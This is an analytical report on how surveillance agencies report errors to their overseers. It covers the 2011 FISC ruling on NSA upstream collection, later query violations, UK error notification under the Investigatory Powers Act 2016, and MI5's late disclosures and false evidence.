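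Single messages made up most of the collection. A single message can also be wholly domestic if it mentions a target and travels through a foreign server or a monitored international link. The reviewers had set these transactions aside as soon as they saw that each held only one message. When the court pointed out this gap, the NSA looked again but gave no estimate of how many were domestic. It said only that domestic messages should be rarer among single messages than among bundles, and certainly no more common.

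Bates turned that statement into a number:

- Ten of the 5,081 bundles contained a domestic message, or 0.197 percent.
- Ninety percent of 13.25 million transactions is 11,925,000 single messages.
- At the same rate, about 23,000 of them would be domestic, or 46,000 a year.

Most of the well-known estimate that the NSA acquired "tens of thousands" of domestic communications a year comes from an upper limit. When giving that limit, Bates wrote only that the NSA "may be acquiring as many as 46,000", but elsewhere in the opinion he described the tens of thousands as likely, and then as something the government knew. The NSA's statement does not support that much confidence, since it sets no minimum. The limit is also uncertain because it is based on the same ten bundles. Using the NSA's own range for bundles in the calculation puts the limit anywhere between about 18,000 and 88,000 a year.

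The total could be higher for two other reasons. A bundle counted once even if it held several domestic messages. In another 224 bundles, the reviewers could not tell where the account's user was, even after an intensive second look. The NSA asked the court to presume that none of these contained a domestic message. Bates accepted that the number was probably small but would not presume it was zero. If one in ten of the 224 did contain one, the count would rise from ten bundles to 32.

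The number of messages between Americans and people abroad is even harder to estimate, because the reviewers stopped analysing a message once they had placed one party outside the United States. Nobody counted how many of the remaining messages involved Americans with no connection to a target, so Bates had to infer the number from the "active user" of each bundle, the person whose account was exchanging data with a provider at the time.

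| Active user | Bundles a year | What Bates inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The target, abroad | 300,000–400,000 | All messages are probably to or from the target |
| Someone else, in the United States | 7,000–8,000 | Most messages are with other people in the country |
| Someone else, abroad | 1.3–1.4 million | Most messages are between foreigners, but some involve Americans |
| Unknown | 97,000–140,000 | No safe presumption |

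For the largest group, Bates reasoned that if only 1 percent of the bundles held one message involving an American or a person in the United States, the group would add more than 10,000 such messages a year. The 1 percent was an illustration, and nobody had measured the real share. The four groups make up only about 70 percent of all bundles, and the published text does not account for the rest.

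The estimate is therefore rough, but the sample showed that the problem was real, which years of official descriptions had not done. This required a close reading of about 5,000 bundles. The court could have asked for the same exercise in 2008, before it first approved the programme.

### What Bates found unlawful

FISA requires targeting procedures that are reasonably designed to prevent the NSA from intentionally collecting any message when it knows at the time that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. The government argued that it collected domestic messages unintentionally, because its technical safeguards had failed. Bates rejected this argument because the equipment was working as designed, and an agency that knows its equipment will pick up domestic messages intends to collect them.

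The government won on this point anyway because of the word "known" in the law, which Bates applied to each message separately. When the equipment copied a transaction, it could not identify who was at each end of every message inside, so the NSA never knew that a particular message was domestic, although it knew that some were. This reading makes the test easier to pass with less capable equipment. Bates thought the NSA had circumvented the spirit of the law, but he applied the text as Congress had written it.

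Bates found the minimization procedures inadequate, however, because of how the NSA planned to store the bundles. He accepted that the NSA could not avoid collecting whole bundles and that its limits on sharing their contents were adequate. But an analyst who opened a bundle had to deal only with the messages worth using. If the analyst noticed a wholly domestic message, the NSA would delete the whole bundle. Otherwise, the rest went back into the database for at least five years, with no mark to warn the next analyst that it was from a bundle or contained Americans' messages.

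Bates concluded that these rules tended to maximise the storage of irrelevant material, while FISA requires agencies to minimise it. The government had not shown why it could not do better, for example by restricting access to a small group of trained analysts, marking the bundles or deleting them sooner. At the hearing a government representative had conceded that "it's pretty clear that it would be better" to mark them, but the NSA had not yet studied whether it could.

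Bates decided the constitutional question on the same faults. He held that the NSA did not need a warrant, because the court had long recognised an exception for foreign intelligence, but that the collection still had to be reasonable. The government pointed out that the protected messages were a tiny part of some 26.5 million transactions a year, but Bates replied that tens of thousands of private messages was still a very large number.

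The government also called the collection incidental. The FISCR had accepted incidental collection in the Yahoo case, but there the people affected had been in direct contact with a target. The dentist's patient had no such contact, and the patient's message was in the NSA's database only because it had travelled in the same bundle as another message, so the government had little need to keep it. Bates held that the procedures, as applied to these bundles, violated the Fourth Amendment.

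The domestic single messages supplied most of the headline estimate but had almost no effect on the ruling. Each mentioned a target's address, so Bates thought they were reasonably likely to contain foreign intelligence and raised less concern. The ruling would stand even if the figure of 46,000 were far too high.

The ruling was also fairly narrow. Bates approved the collection of telephone calls, messages from service providers and bundles in which the target was known to be the active user. The disputed part made up about 5.4 percent of the NSA's internet collection under Section 702. The government had 30 days to correct the defects or stop collecting the other bundles.

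### Two earlier misstatements

In a footnote, Bates wrote that this was the "third instance in less than three years" in which the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme.

The earliest of these concerned telephone records. From May 2006, the court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' calls in bulk, provided analysts searched them only with terms that met a set standard. The government repeatedly assured the court that analysts were doing so. In March 2009, the court concluded that the NSA had routinely used search terms that did not meet the standard, and that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

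Soon afterwards, the government made a similar admission about a programme that collected metadata from internet communications. The court had specified in 2004 which kinds of data the NSA could take, and the NSA had exceeded those limits from the beginning. Almost every record contained some data that the court had not authorised. The NSA discovered this only through a full review, which it finished in August 2009.

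The telephone error lasted almost three years and the metadata error about five. The upstream error lasted at least two years and eight months, counting from the court's first approval under Section 702 in September 2008, and the NSA had been collecting transactions before then. In each case the description of the system was wrong from the start, so the court relied on false information when it later checked whether the NSA was following the rules.

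### The new procedures

According to Lawfare, the government considered appealing but did not. It submitted new minimization procedures on 31 October, 28 days after the ruling, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved them in its *Memorandum Opinion* of 30 November 2011.

The NSA now had to separate out the bundles whose active user was in the United States or at an unknown location. Only specially trained analysts could open these bundles, and they had to destroy any that contained a wholly domestic message. Any bundle they released into the general databases stayed permanently marked. An analyst who wanted to use a message from any bundle had to check whether it was domestic and whether it was to, from or about a target, and record the answers. If the message involved an American and had no link to a target, the NSA could use it only to protect against an immediate threat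 to life. The NSA could keep unneeded upstream data for at most two years after the certification expired, down from five.

These rules closely followed Bates's suggestions, but they left most bundles in the general databases. Going by the NSA's estimates, the separated groups made up only about one bundle in 20.

The procedures also banned analysts from searching upstream internet data with Americans' names, addresses or other identifiers. According to emptywheel's *At the Moment NSA Shut Down the PRTT Metadata Dragnet* (2017), an exception weakened this protection by letting the NSA copy metadata from the bundles it did not have to separate, then search the copies for Americans.

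### The criminal bar on using unlawful collection

The new procedures covered future collection but did not settle what the NSA could do with the data it already had. That question involved section 1809(a)(2), which makes it a crime to use or disclose information that a person knows, or has reason to know, came from electronic surveillance not authorised by statute. In an earlier case, the court had held that this section prevented it from letting the government use certain upstream data.

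Because of the condition about knowledge, correcting the record with the court has its own legal effect. Before the letter of 2 May, an NSA analyst who used a message from the dentist's bundle had no obvious reason to doubt that the collection was lawful, but that excuse was much weaker after the ruling. An agency that reports an error may therefore be unable to keep using the information, while one that never checks its own systems can plead ignorance for longer.

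On 13 October 2011 the court ordered the government to address the criminal statute, and in November the government replied that the statute did not apply. In April 2012 the NSA made a "corporate decision" to purge all the upstream data it could identify from before 31 October 2011, and it had finished by that September. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012), issued that month, found that the court no longer needed to decide whether the statute applied, because the NSA had removed most of the risk.

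The court never settled whether an approval based on a false description authorises what the agency was actually doing. If it does, a misleading application could make unlawful surveillance lawful. Otherwise, agency staff could commit crimes by using information they thought a judge had approved, though the knowledge requirement would protect most of them.

Some older data survived the purge because the NSA had stored it in places where nobody could still recognise it as upstream data. The court accepted that the criminal bar did not cover this data, since nobody could know or have reason to know where it came from. That follows from the bar's wording, but it means that poor labelling can exempt unlawfully collected data, and that an agency with better records would have had to delete more.

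The NSA also had to trace its reports based on the old data. It confirmed that some relied entirely on messages to, from or about proper targets. For the others, it told recipients not to use or share the contents without its permission. If a recipient asked for permission, the NSA would check whether other sources supported the report, then revise or cancel it if necessary.

### The ban that analysts kept breaking

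Five years later, the government told the court that NSA analysts had been breaking the ban on searching upstream data for Americans far more often than it had previously disclosed. It reported this orally on 24 October 2016 and in writing on 26 October, the court's deadline for reviewing that year's certifications.

The NSA's inspector general had found the problem by checking searches from the first three months of 2015. The check covered only some NSA systems and certain known Americans whom the government was already targeting under other parts of FISA. Preliminary results from further reviews suggested that the violations were widespread in every period examined. The published opinion leaves out the number of searches and analysts.

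The government had not mentioned these reviews at Judge Rosemary Collyer's hearing on 4 October. At a second hearing on 26 October, she attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

The NSA mainly blamed human error, but the design of its software also contributed. Some systems searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst opted out, the same kind of default that led FBI staff into accidental searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the reviews had left out every system not connected to the NSA's tool for auditing searches. In March 2017, more than five years after the ban took effect, the NSA was still completing a list of the systems that held upstream data and the tools that could search it.

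Other parts of the 2011 remedy had worked badly too. No analysts ever received the training they needed to open the separated bundles. This did little harm to privacy, since it meant nobody was supposed to read them. But from April 2015 to January 2016, a technical error may have led the NSA to label some bundles that should have been separated as ones in which the target was the active user, and so to leave them in the general databases.

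The NSA had also labelled some upstream messages as coming from service providers, which probably exposed them to the banned searches. The government took 11 months to send the court a preliminary notice about this, and said the delay was partly because the NSA was working on a remedy. Collyer found that unpersuasive, because a preliminary notice should not wait for a remedy.

She gave the government until the end of January 2017 to produce a plan. When it asked for another extension, to 26 May, she allowed it only until 28 April. On 30 March the government proposed to end "about" collection altogether. The NSA would collect a bundle only if the target was the active user, and would destroy the internet transactions in its main upstream databases that it had acquired up to 17 March. It could keep certain records derived from them, including intelligence reports and transcripts. If the NSA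 discovered an "about" message collected after that date, it would have to destroy the message and report an incident to the court.

Collyer approved the plan on 26 April 2017. She also lifted the ban on searching upstream data for Americans, because the remaining messages were all to or from targets and resembled the rest of the Section 702 data. She wrote that her approval applied only to future searches and did not excuse the earlier ones, so emptywheel was unfair to accuse her of retroactively blessing the improper searches. Still, after its analysts broke the rules, the NSA gained permission to search upstream data, although that collection was now smaller and less intrusive.

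### How quickly did the government correct itself?

Lawfare wrote that the government "acted swiftly" in 2011, which is accurate for the weeks after the ruling. The government had also itself brought the facts to the court, at the risk of losing a source of intelligence it considered unique. No published evidence shows that officials set out to deceive the court about bundles.

ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor* argues that the government often reports violations late to a court that cannot check for itself. The upstream case fits that description. The court repeatedly approved the programme while misunderstanding how it worked, and its own yearly reviews did not reveal the mistake. Whoever configured the equipment presumably knew that it copied whole transactions, so the information existed inside the NSA. Either it did not reach the lawyers who wrote to the court, or they did not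 see why it mattered.

The events of 2016 make the favourable reading harder to accept. By then the NSA knew that the court had once found upstream collection unconstitutional and had approved it again only under strict conditions, yet it did not ensure that its software enforced one of the most important conditions. emptywheel argues that the searches were out of control by 2015 at the latest, and that the NSA should have shut the collection down two years before it did. The redactions make it impossible to judge how many searches there were, but the NSA could not reliably tell the court that its staff were obeying the ban when it could not list the systems the ban covered.

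The 2011 rules required the NSA's analysts to recognise risky data and remember which databases not to search. The 2017 remedy required less of them, because after "about" collection ended, the dentist's bundle should no longer have entered those databases.

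## How the UK reports errors and decides whom to tell

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to tell people about some errors that affected them, whereas nobody had to tell the dentist's patient that the NSA had stored a private message it had no good reason to keep. The Commissioner can do this only after learning of the error, and very few errors lead to people being told. The figures in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) add up to about 1,850 errors by public authorities that year, and the Commissioner found none of them serious enough to tell the people affected.

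### What an authority must report

Section 231 of the Act defines a "relevant error" as a public authority's failure to meet a legal requirement that a Judicial Commissioner can review, where the failure also fits a description in a code of practice. The Home Office drafts the codes and Parliament approves them, so the government has a large say in which failures count.

The June 2025 *Interception of communications code of practice* covers unlawful interception, breaches of the extra safeguards for sensitive material such as lawyers' messages, and breaches of the limits on using and sharing intercepted material. Its examples include a mistyped phone number, a failure to stop when a warrant ends, and keeping material for too long. The FBI's 72 million items would fit the last example. A relevant error can occur only after interception has begun, so a wrong digit corrected in the draft warrant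 does not count.

Most British errors involve communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, or which customer uses a number, but not what anyone said. The 2018 code for this data divided errors into "recordable" and "reportable" ones. If a police officer mistyped a phone number and no such number existed, the error was recordable, and the force kept a record that inspectors could check on their next visit. If the number belonged to a stranger and the phone company sent the stranger's records, the error was reportable, and the force had to notify the Commissioner.

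The current *Communications data code of practice*, also from June 2025, has a single category of relevant error, which covers only cases where someone wrongly acquired or disclosed data. Near misses no longer have a category of their own. IPCO still encourages authorities to record mistakes they catch before an application goes for approval, because these can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone.

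Section 235(6) requires a public authority to report any relevant error "of which it is aware", so like Rule 13 it covers only errors that have been discovered. Unlike Rule 13, which puts the duty on the government alone, it also requires telephone, internet and postal companies to report an authority's error when they notice it. A company that receives a request with an impossible date, for example, must report the error to the overseer.

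The 2024 amendments to the Act extended the duty to errors described in codes under older laws, which cover informants, undercover officers and physical surveillance. According to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), authorities were already reporting these errors in practice.

### When the clock starts

An authority that makes an interception error must notify the Commissioner as soon as reasonably practicable, and within ten working days at most. For communications data, the 2018 code allowed five working days. The new code's deadline is "no later than five to ten working days", which an authority could reasonably read as ten.

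These limits are more precise than the American "immediately", but they start later. They run from when "appropriate internal governance processes" have established that a relevant error occurred, so an authority with slow processes gets more time. To limit this delay, both codes require authorities to confirm a suspected error as quickly as they reasonably can, and allow the Commissioner to review their internal processes. The interception code also requires authorities to state when they first suspected the error, so the Commissioner can see how long they took to confirm it. The communications data code does not require this, although it covers far more errors.

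A case at the housing ministry shows how long the first stage can take. The ministry was investigating building owners who had failed to replace unsafe cladding, and it hired contractors who gathered information through intermediaries. In two operations, the intermediaries used a false cover story to question 17 people who knew the leasehold industry. Neither the intermediaries nor the people they questioned knew that the client was a government department. Legally, this counted as using covert human sources, for which the ministry had no policies or authorisation. Staff raised concerns in July 2023, and the ministry reported the errors in late October, after internal inquiries and legal advice. IPCO described this as swift. Three months may have been reasonable for a difficult legal question, but the ten-day limit does little to speed up such cases because it starts only after the legal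 advice arrives.

If the authority does not yet have all the facts, it must send an initial notification and estimate when the rest will follow. The full report covers the cause, any intrusion on bystanders, what the authority has done about the error and how it will prevent another. For interception, the authority must also state how much material it obtained and whether it has destroyed that material.

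### Errors by phone and internet companies

A company's own mistake is never a relevant error, even if it does the same damage as one. If the police ask for the records of the right number and the phone company sends someone else's, the police must tell the Commissioner. But the Commissioner cannot declare the error serious, and section 231 gives the person whose records were sent no right to be told.

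Companies made 360 of the 1,730 communications data errors in IPCO's figures for 2024. They reported 39 of these directly, and public authorities reported the other 321. Early that year, a fault in one company's retrieval system produced anomalies in the records it sent to every police force in the country. Because the fault was the company's, IPCO's role was limited. It investigated far enough to satisfy the Commissioner that nobody had suffered harm, and approved a safer way to send requests until the company repaired the system.

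The 2024 amendments partly close this gap through rules on personal data breaches, such as the accidental disclosure of a customer's records. A company reports a breach involving communications data to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. In some cases the company must also send the report to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Interception is more secret, so a company that cannot report a breach to the Information Commissioner reports it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner instead, and a Judicial Commissioner passes the details to the Information Commissioner. If the Information Commissioner considers the breach serious, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner decides whether telling the customer is in the public interest. A customer who is told can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

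The intelligence agencies must normally tell the Information Commissioner about a serious data breach, but not if the breach is also a relevant error. They then report it only to IPCO, which has no power to enforce data protection law. IPCO has said it could see no clear reason for this exemption and has asked the government to reconsider it.

### The test for telling someone

Suppose a detective in Leeds mistypes a suspect's phone number and receives three months of a teacher's call records. They show that she rang a divorce lawyer and a cancer clinic. The detective notices the mistake, deletes the records and reports the error. Section 231 then takes the Commissioner through these steps:

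1. The Commissioner asks the police force for its submissions. The teacher cannot make any, because she does not know about the error.
2. The Commissioner decides whether the error is serious, which requires that it caused her "significant prejudice or harm". A breach of her rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the right to respect for private life, is not sufficient by itself.
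3. If the error is serious, the Commissioner decides whether telling her is in the public interest. The seriousness of the error and its effect on her count in favour. Possible damage to national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the intelligence services counts against.
4. If the error passes both tests, the Commissioner must tell her about it and about any right to apply to the Tribunal. She must also get the details she needs to use that right, although the Commissioner can hold some back for the same reasons of secrecy.

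The teacher's case would probably fail at the second step. The detective has seen some very private facts about her, but nothing else has happened to her. Section 231(7) would then bar the Commissioner from telling her, because it allows a person to be informed of a relevant error only under this test. Under the previous rules, the official who oversaw communications data had discretion to tell people about errors in less serious cases.

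The same test applies to deliberate misuse. An officer who listens to a neighbour's calls commits a crime, and the interception code also requires the authority to follow the error procedure. But if the officer tells no one what the neighbour said, it may be hard to show that the neighbour suffered significant harm.

Asking IPCO directly is unlikely to help. In November 2023 a man named Horsfall asked whether anyone had reported errors involving his calls with his lawyers. He thought the prison service or the Ministry of Justice had disclosed the calls to Merseyside Police. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny that any such errors had been reported. A year later, according to IPCO, the High Court refused him permission to challenge that response. The 2024 amendments also created an absolute exemption from freedom of information law for material that other public bodies hold about the Judicial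 Commissioners' work.

That leaves the Tribunal, which normally considers complaints made within a year of the conduct but can accept later ones where that is fair. The extension matters because someone who does not know about an error has no reason to complain within the year.

### Errors, investigations and findings since 2018

The error counts in the table come from IPCO's report for 2024, which was still the latest on IPCO's *Annual Reports* page in August 2026. The findings come from IPCO's 2018 report; Jacques (2022), *Report published on use of covert powers*, for 2020; IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* (2024) for 2022; and IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025). Dashes mark missing figures.

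| Year | Communications data errors | Intelligence agency errors | Investigated as potentially serious | Found serious | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 903 | 106 | – | 8 | The person affected in each case |
| 2019 | 1,011 | 218 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 1,005 | 121 | 29 | 4 | – |
| 2021 | 1,259 | 158 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,032 | 238 | 12 | None of 11; one before the Tribunal | – |
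| 2023 | 1,551 | 222 | 11 | 2 | Those affected in both cases |
| 2024 | 1,730 | 333 | 9 | 0 | Nobody |

The communications data column includes errors by companies but not by the intelligence agencies. Neither column covers police surveillance and informants, which accounted for another 82 errors in 2024, or interception by law enforcement.

Communications data errors rose by 72 percent between 2020 and 2024, while applications for the data rose by 31.5 percent, so greater use explains only part of the increase. A change in the rules also contributed. After the Home Office advised in 2023 that some online records from banks, streaming services and connected cars counted as communications data, officers who kept requesting them in the old way were making errors. Errors in 2024 were still equal to only about 0.5 percent of the 345,567 authorisations, and more than two-thirds of the errors involved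 a wrong identifier, date or time.

Some of the increase at the intelligence agencies comes from closer checking. MI5 began to audit the reasons its staff record for examining bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no interest to it. Its errors in this category rose from 43 to 113 in a year, and most were typing mistakes. MI5 also found that it had not cut off access to a covert camera after the authorisation ended. It then reviewed its other cameras and found ten similar cases.

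Interception errors at the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime, rose from 18 to 47. The agency found some of them by looking for old problems, but IPCO also found poor training and staff who did not follow guidance. The rate had not begun to fall by the end of 2024, and the Commissioner raised the matter with the agency's head.

IPCO can act when it loses confidence in an authority. In late 2021, it found several communications data errors at the UK National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping, which protects government buildings from listening devices. The Commissioner told the authority to stop approving its own requests, and restored that power only after an inspection in December 2022.

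Investigations into potentially serious errors fell from 29 in 2020 to nine in 2024, while reported errors rose. Better prevention may be one reason. Since 2017 the police have had extra checks, including review by a colleague, for the kind of request most likely to send officers to the wrong home. But IPCO chooses which errors to investigate, so the totals don't show whether the fall reflects safer police work or stricter selection.

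### A shortened internet address

The riskiest request asks an internet company which customer was using an Internet Protocol (IP) address at a given moment. The address is a string of numbers identifying a connection, and companies often reassign it from one customer to another. A missing digit or the wrong time zone can therefore point to a different household. Jacques reported that all four errors involving significant harm in 2020 arose from such requests, and that three of the four cases concerned the uploading of indecent images.

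In one of the 2024 cases, a public authority was tracing several IP addresses in an investigation into child grooming. Police officers questioned people at a home connected to one of the addresses but found no link to the main suspect. Someone then suspected a mistake, and a review found that the IP address had been cut short for technical reasons. The internet company had pointed this out in a declaration attached to the data, so the warning was available before the visit.

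The Commissioner decided that the visit had not caused the occupants significant prejudice or harm. The occupants may well disagree, since a neighbour could have watched the police arrive, and suspicion of child grooming is among the most damaging a person can face. IPCO's published account does not record how the occupants reacted or whether the police explained the mistake. Section 231(7) binds only the Commissioner, so it would not have stopped the police from apologising.

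IPCO described the nine investigations as cases in which police went to the wrong address while trying to protect people in crisis. That description fits the grooming investigation badly. Officers did go to the wrong address, but such a mistake is easier to forgive when they are looking for a suicidal caller than when they question a family about child abuse. IPCO's own case notes record visits to the wrong address in only four of the nine investigations, including this one. Three others involved requests for data without lawful authority, and investigators obtained the data in two of them.

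The errors that have led to notification have usually done more visible damage. One of the two serious errors of 2023 led to a wrongful arrest. *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* (2019), by the Bingham Centre, a research institute that studies the rule of law, examined the 2017 figures. Errors that year led police to arrest 19 people or search their premises, and the Commissioner notified eight people. The Centre inferred that an arrest would probably lead to notification and that a search usually would. The grooming case suggests that being visited and questioned is not enough to lead to notification.

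### The migrants' phones

The other serious error of 2023 affected far more people. By 2020, Home Office officers were taking mobile phones from all asylum seekers who crossed the Channel in small boats, under an unpublished policy. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The small boats storm and the unlawful seizure of mobile phones* (2022), everyone who later sued had received a "receipt" claiming that the phone was believed to contain evidence of immigration offences. It also told them to hand over the PIN and warned that refusing was a crime. The warning was false because officers needed a judge's permission to demand a PIN.

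Lawyers for a man known as HM wrote to the Home Office at the end of November 2020, and lawyers for two others contacted it in January 2021, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. According to the High Court's main judgment, *HM (R on the application of) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the department began to concede parts of the case in June 2021 and referred a data breach to the Information Commissioner on 8 July. The claimants did not get the referral document until 28 January 2022, after the court ordered its release during the hearing.

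The court ruled that the seizures were unlawful because the policy was secret and applied to everyone. The policies on keeping the phones and extracting their data also broke the Convention and data protection law. The Morning Star's *Home Office's unlawful policy of seizing Channel-crossing asylum seekers' phones* reported that the court ordered the department to tell everyone affected, and that hundreds of people could claim compensation.

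The Commissioner's own notice, *Notification from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to those affected by an error* (2023), appeared on IPCO's website in May 2023, two and a half years after the first lawyer's letter. A public notice is a sensible way to address people whom officials may struggle to find, although an asylum seeker who has moved several times could easily miss it.

By then the courts had already exposed the policy. They could do so because the owners knew their phones had been taken and had receipts to show a lawyer. If officials had copied the same data remotely, the owners would have had no receipts and would have depended on someone inside the Home Office to report the error.

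### Is the threshold too high?

The Bingham Centre told Parliament during the drafting of the Act that the proposed approach to notification was a matter of "profound concern". The Centre accepted that national security can justify keeping an error secret from someone it has harmed, but it objected to the law's presumption against telling people and the lack of any later review. If the Commissioner withholds an error because of a live investigation, for example, nobody has to reconsider when the investigation ends. The Centre proposed a review every five years, with notification once the reason for secrecy has gone, but Parliament did not adopt the proposal.

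The Centre also complained that the public cannot tell how often secrecy prevents notification. The annual report must give the number of serious errors and the number of people informed, but one error can affect hundreds of people, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many people were not told. Publishing the number of people harmed but not told would solve this without identifying anyone.

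In the years with clear figures, however, secrecy does not seem to have been the main reason people were not told. The Commissioner notified those affected by all eight serious errors in 2018 and decided to do so for both in 2023. There were no serious errors in 2024. Nearly all the other errors failed the harm test before the Commissioner considered the public interest. A five-yearly review would therefore probably have changed little in those years, while a lower harm threshold would have changed much more.

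There is a good case for some threshold. Most errors are slips that staff notice quickly, and sending more than a thousand letters a year about them would alarm people and do little good. Some letters would also alert a suspect, for example when police watched the right person for a day too long. Telling the teacher in Leeds could require a further intrusion, because someone might have to look up who owns the mistyped number. IPCO also says that authorities have a strong culture of self-reporting and report most errors themselves.

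The harm test still has weaknesses. The Commissioner must consult the authority that made the error but need not consult the person affected, who is usually unaware of it, as IPCO noted in its 2018 report. The authority may not know about all the harm. For example, an officer may know that a visit lasted ten minutes but not that the occupant's employer heard about it. The test also relies on candid reports, and MI5 did not always report candidly on its handling of data.

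These arguments support a threshold but not the ban in section 231(7). Without the ban, the Commissioner could choose not to notify people about thousands of typing errors and still write to the family in the grooming case, or to someone whose records an officer had looked up out of spite. Parliament could also treat deliberate misuse as serious even if the victim cannot show further harm.

### What Americans are told

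American surveillance law has no equivalent of section 231, and neither NSD nor the FISC has a general duty to tell the person an incident concerns. FISA requires notice in a few situations, most of them unrelated to errors.

Notice is required in some cases besides that of criminal defendants. If the Attorney General approves an emergency wiretap and the court later refuses to authorise it, the judge must notify any U.S. person named in the application. The government can ask to delay that notice for up to 90 days, and if it shows good cause again, the court must drop the notice altogether. After a secret physical search of an American's home, the Attorney General must tell the resident once they decide that national security no longer requires secrecy.

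None of these rules would help the machine-tool dealer in Ohio if her neighbour at the FBI searched for her messages. A woman in the same position in Britain probably wouldn't be told about the search either, unless it had caused her significant harm, but she could at least complain to the Tribunal if she suspected one.

Members of Congress have given themselves better protection under RISAA, which requires the FBI to notify a member if it uses their name or other personal details as a query term, whether or not the query was proper. The Director can withhold the notice if it would impede an investigation, but only until that danger has passed or the investigation ends. This is close to the delayed notification the Bingham Centre wanted for everyone in Britain.

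## When an agency reports late or misleads its overseer

Staff at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, recorded serious problems with stored data in late 2014, but MI5 did not tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner until February 2019. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), a case brought by two campaign groups, reconstructs what happened in between from MI5's own papers.

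### Data that MI5 kept too long

The problems were in a "technology environment", a set of computer systems in which MI5 stored and analysed data obtained under warrants. MI5 had to destroy every copy of this data once it had no lawful reason to keep it. In November 2014 an internal minute recorded that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need, and that staff looking for material to disclose in a court case might miss some of that material. In January 2016 a compliance team found that data might be sitting in "ungoverned spaces", and an undated paper compared much of the environment to the "wild west". By March 2017 MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information lawfully.

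MI5 called all this a compliance "risk" and rated it red, amber or green. The Home Office, which oversees MI5 on the Home Secretary's behalf, learned of a red rating in December 2016. Its officials took the rating as a warning about the future. They met MI5 about it in February 2017, but nobody took minutes, and they never established which legal duties MI5 might be breaching. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected this way of thinking and quoted a Canadian judge who had criticised the same habit in Canada's intelligence service. An agency can weigh a risk against the benefits of an operation, but it may not treat a breach of the law that way.

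In June 2018 the Home Office noted that MI5 would brief the Commissioner. On 18 October MI5 said a briefing was no longer necessary because the rating had improved to amber. But an MI5 committee paper from two weeks earlier had rated legal compliance risks red, and that month MI5's Executive Board learned that the systems were not handling data in line with the law. On 28 November MI5's deputy head told the Home Office there was no need to brief the Home Secretary either.

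In December 2018, MI5's information policy director advised the board to report as soon as possible. A board committee agreed on 24 January 2019. A week later, the deputy head wrote to the Commissioner that the work of adopting the new surveillance law had "gone well so far". MI5 gave notice on 21 February and briefed the Commissioner on 27 February.

The Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, demanded a written explanation and sent in inspectors on 18 March. On 5 April, 37 days after the briefing, he ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly handled the data unlawfully, and that ministers and Judicial Commissioners had approved warrants without knowing the true position. He put MI5 into what amounted to "special measures". The Judicial Commissioners would probably refuse MI5's warrant applications unless it could show that it would handle new material lawfully.

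This worked quickly. In May, MI5 disclosed possible problems in two areas of another computer environment and admitted it had known of some risk there since 2016. By October, after three more inspections, Fulford was confident that MI5 was meeting the required standards, although it had only begun deleting the old data.

MI5 said it had not understood the problems well enough until late 2018. Fulford thought its board had seen them clearly by January 2018 at the latest, and called the failure to properly disclose them inexcusable. Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the affair for the Home Secretary, found no attempt to hide information. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had no evidence of such an attempt either, and called the delay a "serious misjudgement". That is generous, because MI5 knew what it could lose by reporting. Its board had received a paper in October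 2018 warning that the Commissioner might refuse further warrants.

### What the Tribunal decided

The Tribunal ruled on 30 January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014, more than a year before the date MI5 had conceded. It also found that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by approving warrants without asking how serious the reported problems were. Warrants issued between late 2014 and 5 April 2019 were unlawful where the safeguards were missing. MI5 accepted that it should have notified its overseer in 2016. (The judgment's conclusions give the year as 2018, but the body of the text gives 2016 several times.)

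MI5 had also broken its duty of candour, which requires a public body to give a court the relevant facts even when they damage its case. In an earlier case, which Privacy International started in 2015, MI5 had not disclosed failings in its use of bulk communications data. Four weeks after the ruling, Privacy International applied to reopen that case.

The practical consequences were mild. The Tribunal refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, because either step would have badly damaged national security. It pointed out that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion for too long. It awarded no compensation and declined to blame any individual, describing the affair as a widespread corporate failure.

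One of its reasons for refusing compensation was that there was no evidence of harm to any individual. But it is hard to see who could have produced that evidence, because the people whose data MI5 kept did not know about it, and MI5 itself had not fully understood what data the systems held.

### The false evidence about Agent X

The Tribunal was confident in 2023 that the Commissioner could prevent a repetition. By then MI5 had given false evidence in another matter, and it later misled both the Tribunal and the Commissioner about it.

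The case concerned "Agent X", a neo-Nazi who was an MI5 informant. The BBC was investigating X's abuse of two former partners, one of whom, known as "Beth", later sued MI5. In 2022 the Attorney General sought an injunction to stop the BBC from identifying X. An MI5 witness told the High Court that MI5 had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, that X was an informant.

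According to a judgment published by The National Archives, the court learned that the evidence was false only because De Simone later produced notes and recordings of the conversations. MI5 admitted this in January 2025, nearly three years after the injunction hearing. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* quotes the judges as saying that the truth seemed to have been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5".

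According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, MI5 also gave false information to the Commissioner's office (IPCO), which then rewrote a report on the handling of X. An inspector can check a statement only against other evidence, and MI5 held most of it in this case.

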